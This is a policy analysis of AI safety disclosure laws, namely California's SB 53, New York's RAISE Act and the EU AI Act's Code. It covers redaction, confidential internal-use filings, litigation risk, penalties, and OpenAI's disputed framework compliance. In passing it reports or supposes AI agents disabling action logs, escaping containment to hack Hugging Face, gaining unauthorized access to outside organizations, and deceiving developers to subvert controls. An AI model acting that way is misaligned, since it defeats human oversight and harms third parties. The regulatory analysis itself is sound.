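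A company can also avoid redactions by cutting material before publication. California requires only summaries of risk assessments at release, and every summary leaves things out. If the company deletes an awkward sentence from its draft, it has arguably redacted nothing, so it need not describe the sentence, justify its absence or keep it. Readers are also less likely to notice the gap than they would a visible redaction. The ban on misleading statements limits this tactic only where the omission makes the remaining text materially misleading.

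The five-year rule is narrow for the same reason. It covers the redacted information, not the test logs, drafts and messages behind the document, and the statute doesn't specify when the five years begin. Under the EU Code, a company keeps detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. It keeps its information on serious incidents for at least five years. The duty to track "key decisions" is in a separate paragraph that sets no retention period. A company could argue that the ten-year rule doesn't cover records of those decisions, even though they would best show why it released the model.

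The AI Office receives unredacted frameworks. It also receives unredacted Model Reports, unless national security law requires redactions. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. The published version of a Model Report must describe the results and the mitigations at a high level, but it need not include the justification for proceeding, so a company can keep its reasons from everyone except the regulator.

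### Internal use, reported in confidence

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made companies publish risk assessments for models they use internally. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists the removal of this duty among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Companies now send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary instead. The same changes dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, in which auditors would have read the full assessments.

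Secrecy has a real justification here, because publishing an assessment of how an internal model might get around its monitoring could help a thief or a hostile insider and would reveal an unannounced product to rivals. But the amendment removed public scrutiny from the models with the fewest other outside checks, since an unreleased model has no customers to notice strange behavior and usually no outside researchers to test it.

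The statute does little to make confidential review a substitute for public scrutiny. According to the copy of the law at Counsel Stack, the office must review incident reports from developers, but it has no equivalent duty to review the summaries on internal use. It must restrict access to the summaries to "personnel with a specific need to know". The office may forward incident reports and employee disclosures to other parts of government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. An official who read an alarming summary would have no express authority to send it to the attorney general, who enforces the law. The attorney general arguably has a need to know, but "personnel" more naturally means the office's own staff.

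The law also does not give the office an express power to ask the company follow-up questions, so the office may be left with a summary that contains almost no information. Suppose a company tests its coding agents 2,000 times and in three runs an agent switches off the logs that record its actions. A useful summary would give that rate, describe the tasks and explain what the company changed. The company could instead write that it assessed the risk of agents circumventing oversight and considers it low. An official who received only that sentence could not tell whether agents had switched off the logs in three runs or 300.

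The default three-month interval is also long for this kind of risk, because a company's engineers could adopt a new model, use it to build its successor and retire the original between two filings.

### What California's office has said so far

The office takes filings through a secure portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page that links to the portal, says that developers and members of the public can file in confidence, and it quotes the three-month rule. It doesn't say how many filings the office has received or what the office does with them.

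The first figures should come in an annual report due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's register of agency reports. The report must give "anonymized and aggregated" information about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed, but leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute does not require the report to cover internal use. Outsiders cannot get the missing information through a public records request, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even the versions shared with legislators and the governor may have company secrets removed.

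With so few large developers, almost any detail would identify the company involved, so the report may contain little more than counts. Even those counts could mislead, because they may omit incidents that fall below the reporting threshold. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that OpenAI agents broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting.

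Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. One category of incident requires no injury, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to draw this out, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments had narrowed some categories to events that result in actual harm. A first report could therefore list no incidents even after a year of serious near misses.

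The state's leaders have since treated the definition as too narrow. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Newsom referred to AI agents that had hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. He asked for advice on widening the definition to cover such losses of control, and on whether outside bodies could verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies file. On 27 October an Assembly committee held a hearing on SB 53's results. Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reported that members questioned company executives about agents that had escaped control and promised a package of bills for the next session.

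In November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for broader incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's life, and transparency into automated AI research. The last would reveal some of the internal use that companies now summarize in confidence. All the recommendations need legislation, and Newsom leaves office in January.

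### Whether the regulators can read what they get

California gave this work to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and the agency's cybersecurity center hosts the AI portal. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. An office that receives only qualifying incidents, and summaries with little detail, will have trouble building expertise even if its staff are good.

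New York's office starts with some advantages. The Department of Financial Services has long supervised banks and insurers, so it is used to confidential filings from companies with far more specialists than it has. Large developers also fund the new office through an assessment, which MultiState notes California lacks. The office can therefore hire without competing with firefighting for funds. It has not yet shown how it will use these advantages, because its law does not take effect until January.

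The AI Office has the strongest legal position of the three. It can ask for more samples from a company's tests and for records of the key decisions, and it can act on what it finds. Its difficulty is the amount it has to read. If eight companies each filed four 300-page Model Reports a year, the office would receive 9,600 pages before any updates. In 2025 it reported more than 125 staff, but they cover all of the AI Act's work on general-purpose models and much else. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can alert the office to risks, which helps it know where to look.

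A reader needs experience running similar tests to notice what a safety argument depends on. A lawyer can check that a Model Report contains a safety margin, but recognizing that the margin is too small because the testers used last year's tools requires different training, and the companies pay people with that training very well.

### Candor and scrutiny

Published records reach readers whom no regulator could afford to hire. One of these readers noticed a hidden limit on Claude Fable 5's help with AI development, and Anthropic then made the limit visible. Competitors are also useful readers because they know which results are hard to get and have a strong incentive to point out weak claims.

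The same text also reaches customers, investors, attackers and plaintiffs' lawyers. In the comments on the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one reader argued that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a motive to avoid the subject of catastrophic risk, because saying nothing is safer than relying on the good-faith exemption. Another commenter, tlevin, replied that companies can't stay silent, because the law makes them publish summaries of their frameworks and assessments. The first reader answered that companies still have a motive to say less in interviews and blog posts.

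The law seems to set a minimum standard for the formal documents, and it may make executives more guarded everywhere else. That effect has not silenced Anthropic, the company that talks most about these risks, which published far more in 2026 than SB 53 required. It might still matter for companies that were already reluctant to talk.

In a confidential filing, a company can describe an unpatched weakness or admit that its staff disagree. The regulator can also compare companies in ways the public cannot. If four developers report to it that their internal agents sometimes disable logging and a fifth does not, the fifth either has a better model or has not looked for the behavior. An official who can ask the fifth developer which is true would learn more than someone who reads only the five companies' polished public summaries.

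If nobody asks questions about a confidential record, confidentiality protects bad reasoning as effectively as it protects candor. The questions an office sends back will soon show companies how closely it reads. A team that gets no reply to a three-line summary has little reason to write three pages next quarter.

Much of the conflict disappears if the law separates the reasons for a decision from details that could help someone misuse the model. A company could publish how it treats uncertain results and who approved a release, and put the prompts that defeated its filters in the confidential file. SB 53 roughly follows this division for released models but not for internal use, where even the company's conclusion stays secret.

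### Risk analysis as evidence

A document kept from the public can still be obtained in a lawsuit. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. SB 53 exempts the summaries on internal use from the public records law, so a journalist can't get them from the state, but an injured person can still seek the company's own copy by suing. Lawsuits over injuries linked to AI have begun. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it had cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o.

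Suppose a safety team writes a memo about a gap in the monitoring of its company's agents that would cost $6 million to close. The team estimates a 1% chance each year of a serious break-in that would do $200 million of damage to outsiders, for an expected loss of $2 million a year, and recommends waiting for a cheaper fix. This is an ordinary risk analysis, and it gives the kind of reasons a regulator would hope to find. If the break-in then happens, the victims' lawyer will tell the jury that the company knew about the gap, put a price on other people's losses and decided that they weren't worth $6 million.

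In a 1973 memo, General Motors engineer Edward Ivey estimated that fires killed about 500 people a year in the company's cars. He valued each life at $200,000, divided the total by the 41 million GM cars on the road and got about $2.40 per car. In 1999 lawyers for six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu used the memo at a trial in Los Angeles, and the jury awarded $4.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

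One verdict can't show whether the jury punished the analysis or the decision not to improve the fuel system. The economist W. Kip Viscusi tried to separate the two in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave nearly 500 jury-eligible people written accounts of a car company that decided against a safety improvement and of the injuries that followed. Different groups read different versions. The company had analyzed costs and benefits in only some of them, and the value it placed on a life varied. One version used $3 million, the figure the federal car-safety regulator used in its own analyses. The participants then decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much.

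The mock jurors punished companies more heavily if the companies had done the analysis. Using the regulator's high value for a life shows more concern for safety, but it tended to raise the award. Viscusi explains this by anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever number is at hand. If jurors want the penalty to exceed what the company expected the deaths to cost, they would award more than $4 million for four deaths valued at $1 million each, and more than $12 million for four valued at $3 million each. When Viscusi asked nearly 100 state judges questions about risk, they made fewer such errors than jurors did.

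The experiment is good evidence that the incentive exists, because the accounts differed mainly in what the company had written down. It is weaker evidence of how large the incentive is, because the participants read short texts and answered alone, without a company lawyer to defend the analysis, other jurors to argue with or a judge to reduce the sum. Analyzing risks should also reduce accidents and therefore trials, but the experiment can't measure this effect because it begins after the accident.

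The easiest precaution for an AI developer is to leave out the numbers. The team could write that it had considered the monitoring gap and would address it in due course. That would keep a jury from anchoring on a figure, but it would also leave a regulator with nothing to check.

### Legal privilege

A company can also move its frank discussion into documents that a court will not make it hand over. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a company prepares because it expects litigation. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a developer can't hide a test score by emailing it to a lawyer.

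Legal privilege can hide much of the argument about what a model's evaluation score means. Suppose a product manager asks the legal department what legal risk the company would face by releasing the model now. The safety team sends its doubts to the lawyer, who weighs them in a privileged memo. The ordinary business record then contains the score, the approval and a sentence saying the decision was carefully considered, while the real reasons are in the lawyer's files.

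Something similar has happened after data breaches. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than 60 interviews with people who handle breaches. They found that lawyers often tell technical investigators not to write a report, or to leave out recommendations, because they fear a court will order its release. In 2020 a federal court did order Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its breach, reasoning that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway.

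That reasoning should make it hard for developers to claim privilege for the assessments that SB 53 and the EU Code require, since they would have to prepare them whether or not anyone sued. Because a court could order a company to hand over these assessments, a cautious company has a motive to say little in them and put its frank analysis elsewhere. Privilege also discourages companies from sharing legal advice with regulators, because most American federal courts treat voluntary disclosure to a regulator as waiving the privilege against everyone else. A company that showed an agency its lawyer's frank memo might have to show it to plaintiffs too.

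### Protected records and missing ones

A legislature could reduce the fear of litigation by limiting how courts may use the record. Congress did this for aviation by barring any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report from evidence in a suit for damages. A similar rule could cover the summaries that developers file on internal use and leave the underlying test results open to discovery. This would make it harder for victims to prove their cases, because the company's own analysis is often the best proof that it knew about a danger. A narrower rule could let courts admit the analysis to show what the company knew but bar its use in setting punitive damages, where Viscusi found the distortion.

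Existing protections are modest. A judge can order the parties to keep documents produced in discovery confidential, which prevents publicity but not liability. Under the EU Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though an American court would not have to follow that rule.

Failing to keep records can also create legal risk, though courts do not always penalize it. Google automatically deleted many employees' chat messages while it was facing antitrust suits. In the case brought by Epic Games, the judge told jurors in 2023 that they could assume the missing messages would have hurt Google, and they found against the company. In the government's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by the lengths to which Google went "to avoid creating a paper trail", but he declined to impose a penalty for it.

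The EU is widening the group of people who may read a company's safety records. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must have in national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence to an injured person, and if the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Duties to document also make it harder for a company to defend never having made a record, which is different from destroying one. Before SB 53, the company with the monitoring gap could have told a jury that nobody in the industry wrote such things down. Now it has a published framework that must describe how it assesses the risk of agents getting around oversight. If its engineers found a gap and it has no analysis of that gap, the victims' lawyer can read the framework to the jury and ask why the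 analysis is missing.

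## How regulators and courts can test the reasons

In a lawsuit, a jury sees a company's safety record only after someone has suffered harm. Regulators can ask for it sooner, but the laws differ in what they let a regulator do with it. Take the invented company whose model solved 52% of a set of hacking tasks and whose framework called for identity checks at 60%. Suppose that this time the company made no allowance for abilities its testers had missed, and released the model without the checks. An official reviewing the release could ask four questions:

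1. Did the company publish or file the documents that the law requires?
2. Are the statements in them true?
3. Did the company follow its own framework?
4. Were its reasons for releasing the model good enough?

Anyone with a web browser can check that a transparency report exists. Officials need the test logs to check whether the report is true, and they need both the logs and a close reading of the framework to check whether the company complied. To judge the reasons, they have to decide whether a company whose last two models gained 6 and 14 points after release could reasonably make no allowance for a gain in the next one. A company's reasons can be inadequate even if its report is true and it kept its commitments.

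| Question | California | New York | EU, for a company that signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents produced? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statements true? | Yes, with a good-faith exemption | Yes | Yes |
| Own framework followed? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the framework itself must be adequate |
| Reasons good enough? | No | No, unless new rules change this | Yes |

### What California can penalize

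Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets SB 53's civil penalty at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a "compliant document", makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Advocacy groups therefore cannot collect it, including the coalition of online safety and consumer groups that sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

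The list does not include giving a bad reason for a release. But when a company has to justify a change to its framework, an attorney general could rely on the word "compliant" to argue that a page headed "Justification" doesn't comply if it explains nothing, though a weak explanation would probably still pass.

Vague promises may give the attorney general a better chance to challenge a company's decision. If a company promised "appropriate" safeguards, a court must decide whether the safeguards were appropriate to determine whether the company kept its promise, which comes close to judging the decision itself. A careful lawyer can prevent this by writing "safeguards that we judge appropriate", because the court could then ask only whether the company had made that judgment.

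The exemption for honest mistakes was a late addition to the bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists it among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. To qualify, a statement must be reasonable as well as honest.

Suppose the company's transparency report describes the model as "below our threshold", although the framework required an allowance that would have raised the score to 62%. If the report's writer knew this, the company did not act in good faith. If the writer had never read the framework, the statement was honest, but a court would probably call it unreasonable. The company would have a much stronger case if it had promised in its framework only to allow for uncertainty, and a note from before the launch recorded the safety team's view that the 60% threshold already included a margin.

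That note would be the company's best evidence, so the exemption gives companies a reason to write down their judgments. This partly offsets their fear of how a jury might read them.

The exemption covers only statements. A company that wrongly but reasonably believed it had run a required test could avoid a penalty for saying so but still face one for skipping the test. OpenAI has already been accused of breaking its own framework.

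The ban on misleading statements also covers smaller companies, but the penalty section names only large developers. A developer with $400 million in revenue that lied about its model would break the law without owing this penalty, though the attorney general might be able to use California's general law against unfair business practices.

### New York's fines and rules

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to PYMNTS. Davis Wright Tremaine describes first fines as "starting at" $1 million, which would make that figure a minimum. A maximum seems more likely, because New York copied so much of California's law and California sets a cap. Earlier versions of the bill set the figures at $10 million and $30 million, according to Mondaq, so both states cut their penalties by 90% before the final text.

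A company can also break New York's law with conduct that is legal in California, because it must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York but has 15 days in California. New York's Department of Financial Services can fine a company $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, but this fine does not depend on the quality of a safety decision. Davis Polk notes that the department's new office will enforce some provisions and the state attorney general will enforce others.

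If the office used its rule-making power to require an explanation for each release, a missing explanation would be a violation, but it is less clear that the office could penalize a weak one. The act sets no standard of acceptable risk for judging explanations, and the legislature repealed the ban on unreasonable risk that would have supplied one. A company would argue that the office was trying to restore the ban by regulation. New York courts can also strike down an agency's rule as arbitrary, so the office would need good reasons for the requirement.

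The office may get further by negotiation. PYMNTS expects reviews that rely heavily on documents, as in the department's cybersecurity work, and possibly consent orders that require operational changes. A consent order is a settlement that the company agrees to, so it can include safeguards the office could not have imposed by itself.

### The AI Office's powers

The EU can do far more. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Office has held since 2 August 2026, each stronger than the one before:

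- It can demand documents and information from any provider of a general-purpose model.
- It can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. Outside experts can do the testing, and the Office can require access to the model and its source code.
- It can require a provider to meet its obligations or add safeguards. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

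In the invented case, the Office could first ask why the company made no allowance for missed abilities. If it found the answer weak, it could hire testers with better scaffolding to run the same 200 tasks. If the model then scored 66%, the Office could seek identity checks based on that result, and nobody would need to settle whether the right allowance had been 6 points or 14.

The Office might not have to order measures, because it can first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies often promise changes to avoid a formal finding against them. A settlement would bring in the safeguards sooner, but it could leave other developers without a ruling on which reasons are good enough.

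Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers that did not sign the Code should expect more requests for information, while signatories can expect more trust. Refusing a request is itself grounds for a fine, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

### How the Office has used them

The Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 providers in August. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk.

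The next requests concerned two failures from the summer, the Hugging Face hack and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, treats this remark as a new step because it came in response to actual incidents. In October Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

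*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations and could open them in December or January. As of 6 December, the Commission would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had announced no fine and no order against a model.

The companies' best defense may be that the Act doesn't apply. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If this defense succeeds, the Office would lose much of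 its power to review decisions about internal use, although signatories to the Code are also supposed to keep risk acceptable during development.

Any case is likely to be slow. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, took effect for the biggest platforms in August 2023. The European Commission opened a case against X (formerly Twitter) within months, but did not issue its first fine under the law, €120 million against X, until December 2025. If Anthropic kept to its recent pace of a new model every seven weeks, it would release about 15 models during a two-year case.

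A draft EU procedure would at least stop companies from avoiding fines by delaying. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that the Office would have five years to impose a fine, that any of six investigative steps would restart the period, and that the total could not exceed ten years. But the Code sets no period for keeping records of a company's key decisions, so the Office might still have time to impose a fine after the best evidence had disappeared. Under the draft, companies could see the Office's file only through outside advisers.

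### Fines for a company with $10 billion in revenue

WSGR Data Advisor (2026) gives the maximum EU fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be 3%, or $300 million.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of annual revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
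| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 3% | 11 days |

The state fines look even smaller compared with the cost of a delay. Suppose building the identity checks would postpone the launch by two months, and the model would earn $50 million a month. Skipping the checks would save the company $100 million. A $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were certain to pay. The EU maximum would deter it only if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of paying the full amount, and regulators rarely impose the maximum.

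California's total fine could grow if a court counted many violations. SB 53's penalty section does not define a single violation, so one broken promise about a model might count once, or once for every week the model stayed on sale. A court would have to count 100 violations to cancel the $100 million gain. Because the fine is flat, it is also smallest relative to revenue for the largest companies. One million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, twenty times the share that the larger company would pay.

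A finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk would probably cost it more than the fine, because it would drive away customers and help anyone who sued the company. An obscure breach of an internal testing rule would not have these effects, so the size of the fine matters more for such breaches.

### Reviewing reasons without remaking the decision

American courts have long reviewed the reasons for decisions they are not supposed to make themselves. The best-known case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which concerned a federal rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration repealed the rule in 1981, before it took effect. The agency reasoned that carmakers planned to install automatic belts in almost every car and that drivers could easily detach most of these belts, so the rule might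 save few lives.

The Supreme Court rejected that explanation. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency could have required airbags, but it had not discussed that option. It had also dismissed the belts too quickly, because a belt that fastens itself stays in use until somebody detaches it. The Court sent the decision back for the agency to reconsider, but did not order it to require airbags. The Court judged the agency on the reasons it had given at the time, not on better ones its lawyers thought of later.

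Under this test, a reviewer would object if the invented company did not mention the 6-point and 14-point gains in its reasons. If the company had discussed them and explained that its threshold already included a margin, the reviewer would let the decision stand, even if the reviewer would have preferred an allowance of 10.

Corporate law is more lenient. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. A shareholder who can't overcome that presumption loses, however badly the decision turned out. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable because they had agreed to sell their company after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of its value. The sale price was well above the market price, but the court found that the directors had done too little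 to learn whether it was high enough.

This test would protect the invented company if its executives had read the results, taken time to consider them and honestly concluded that the model was safe. The reviewer would not ask whether their conclusion properly accounted for the earlier gains.

*Van Gorkom* also shows how companies adapt when courts review the process behind a decision. Boards selling a company now routinely buy a fairness opinion, a letter in which a bank states that the price is fair. Critics doubt the value of many of these letters because the bank often earns much of its fee only if the sale goes through. An AI developer could similarly commission a reassuring review from an evaluator that hopes for more work.

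SB 53 is closer to the business judgment rule, because it leaves the merits of a release to the company and excuses honest, reasonable statements. Unlike that rule, it holds the company to its published framework. It is also more lenient about haste, because the attorney general can't penalize a hasty release unless the haste broke the framework or led to a false statement. New York's act is similar for now. The EU system is closer to *State Farm*, because a signatory must justify its decision in detail and the Office can object that the justification ignores important evidence. The Office can also go further than the Court did in 1983, by testing the model and requiring a different outcome.

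### The cost in delay

Stricter review takes time, but in *State Farm* it also caught a serious omission. The repealed rule would have required automatic restraints starting with 1982 models. After the decision, the government issued a new rule in 1984, and carmakers began phasing in the restraints with 1987 models. The court case took less than two years, and most of the five-year delay came from the repeal and the long phase-in. The agency later credited frontal airbags with saving about 50,000 lives by 2017, though nobody can say how many cars would have had airbags anyway.

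The greater harm may come from agencies preparing for lawsuits. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argue that judicial review pushed the highway safety agency away from writing rules and toward recalls, which needed less justification. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 58 major workplace safety standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average to complete. It listed strict judicial review as one cause, along with procedural requirements and changing priorities. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2012) examined several decades of Interior Department rules and found less reason for concern, because the department had usually completed them fairly quickly.

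Explaining a release would not delay an AI developer by seven years, because the developer doesn't have to publish a draft, collect public comments and answer them, as an agency does when it makes a rule. The delay would depend mostly on whether the company can sell the model during the review. If it can't, even a two-month review could outlast the model's lead over its rivals, and the system would work much like licensing. If the model stays on sale, the company loses little, but a regulator who finds the reasons inadequate may be too late to prevent the harm. The EU leaves models on sale unless the Office intervenes.

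### Compelled opinions and the First Amendment

A US state that wants companies to give reasons must also comply with the First Amendment, which restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) explains that courts start from strict scrutiny when a law regulates speech by its content. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it seldom succeeds. Courts are more lenient with rules on commercial speech, and most lenient when a business must disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, such as food ingredients.

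In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that a California reporting duty for large social media platforms probably violated the First Amendment. The law required platforms to tell the attorney general whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with such posts. The state defended this as transparency about a company's own product. The court applied strict scrutiny because it concluded that a platform could not describe its policies in the state's categories without revealing its opinions on contested political questions. California later settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

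*NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), which the same court decided a month earlier, is closer to AI safety. It concerned a duty on online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. The businesses would have given these assessments to the state in confidence, but the court still treated the duty as compelled speech and found it probably unconstitutional. The court objected because the risk consisted of children seeing speech the state disliked, and it added that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

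SB 53 concerns deaths and property damage, which helps California defend the law. A company that describes how it tests for help with biological weapons isn't taking sides on which opinions people should be able to post. But some developers regard catastrophic AI risk as speculative, and they could argue that the law forces them into a public controversy by requiring them to discuss that risk using the state's definition.

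A case on climate disclosure offers some evidence on whether a duty to give reasons is more open to legal challenge than a duty to report facts. California's SB 253 requires large companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025) reports that business groups challenged both laws as compelled speech. On 18 November 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force. The law firm FBT Gibbons infers that the court was more worried about narrative reports than about figures. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that, at oral argument in January 2026, the judges asked where to draw the line between standardized data and narrative that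 depends on judgment.

The inference is plausible but weak. Morrison Foerster (2025) points out that the court issued no opinion, so it may have suspended SB 261 without thinking the challengers were likely to win. Timing may also explain the suspension, because the first reports were due within six weeks.

A pending case about training data could affect AI laws more directly. Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now SpaceXAI, is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of the data they train on. A federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law, but Lawfare notes that he saw "a distinct possibility" that the company would eventually win. The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could void other disclosure laws. If a court treated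 even a summary of training data as protected speech, SB 53's summaries of test results would be at risk, and so would any duty to give reasons.

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act on First Amendment grounds. The largest developers may see little to gain, since they already publish most of what the laws require and would attract bad publicity by suing. The First Amendment question would be less settled in a New York case, because Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts there.

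If an American state's disclosure rules were challenged, the easiest to defend would be a requirement to report a model's release date and test scores. A requirement to justify changes to a framework would be harder to defend because it calls for an explanation, though one about the company's own document. A duty like the EU's, to argue that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, would be the hardest to defend.

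A state could lower the risk by requiring a company to report, in its own words, the reasons it actually relied on. If the company reports that its security team asked for a 14-point allowance at a meeting and was turned down, a court can treat that as a factual claim, much like a test result. Whether 14 points would have been the right allowance is a matter of opinion, which the state could leave to its own experts.

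## What happened when OpenAI was accused of breaking its framework

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking it. The group made further accusations in September 2026. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws over the hacking of Hugging Face. OpenAI contests all of these claims, and they remain allegations.

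### A disputed clause in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. OpenAI therefore treated the model as good enough at coding to make serious cyber harm possible, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale.

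At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards, and so had broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding.

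OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause. It interpreted the clause as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card it published with the model.

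The two readings give different answers in only one situation:

| Reading of the clause | Model has long-range autonomy | Model lacks long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project: high cyber capability is enough | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| OpenAI: both conditions must hold | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |

OpenAI therefore should have added the safeguards unless it is right about both the clause and the model.

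OpenAI assessed the model using proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but a model can outperform its rivals and still fall short of what OpenAI meant by long-range autonomy. In a lawsuit, the attorney general would have to prove the breach, so the lack of a good test would probably help OpenAI.

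A court would have no settled rule for interpreting the clause. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they often interpret an unclear law that imposes penalties in favor of the defendant, which would help OpenAI. A safety framework resembles both, because a company drafts it and a statute makes it enforceable. The contract rule seems to fit better, since otherwise a company could benefit from its own unclear drafting.

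OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, thought the clause was clear and complained that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor updated the plan before the release. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule first. SB 53 would have let OpenAI rewrite the clause in January if it published a justification. Because OpenAI instead explained its reading in the system card, an honest clarification would look much like a rule changed to fit the result. An internal memo that used the same reading and was written before the tests would be good evidence that the clarification was honest.

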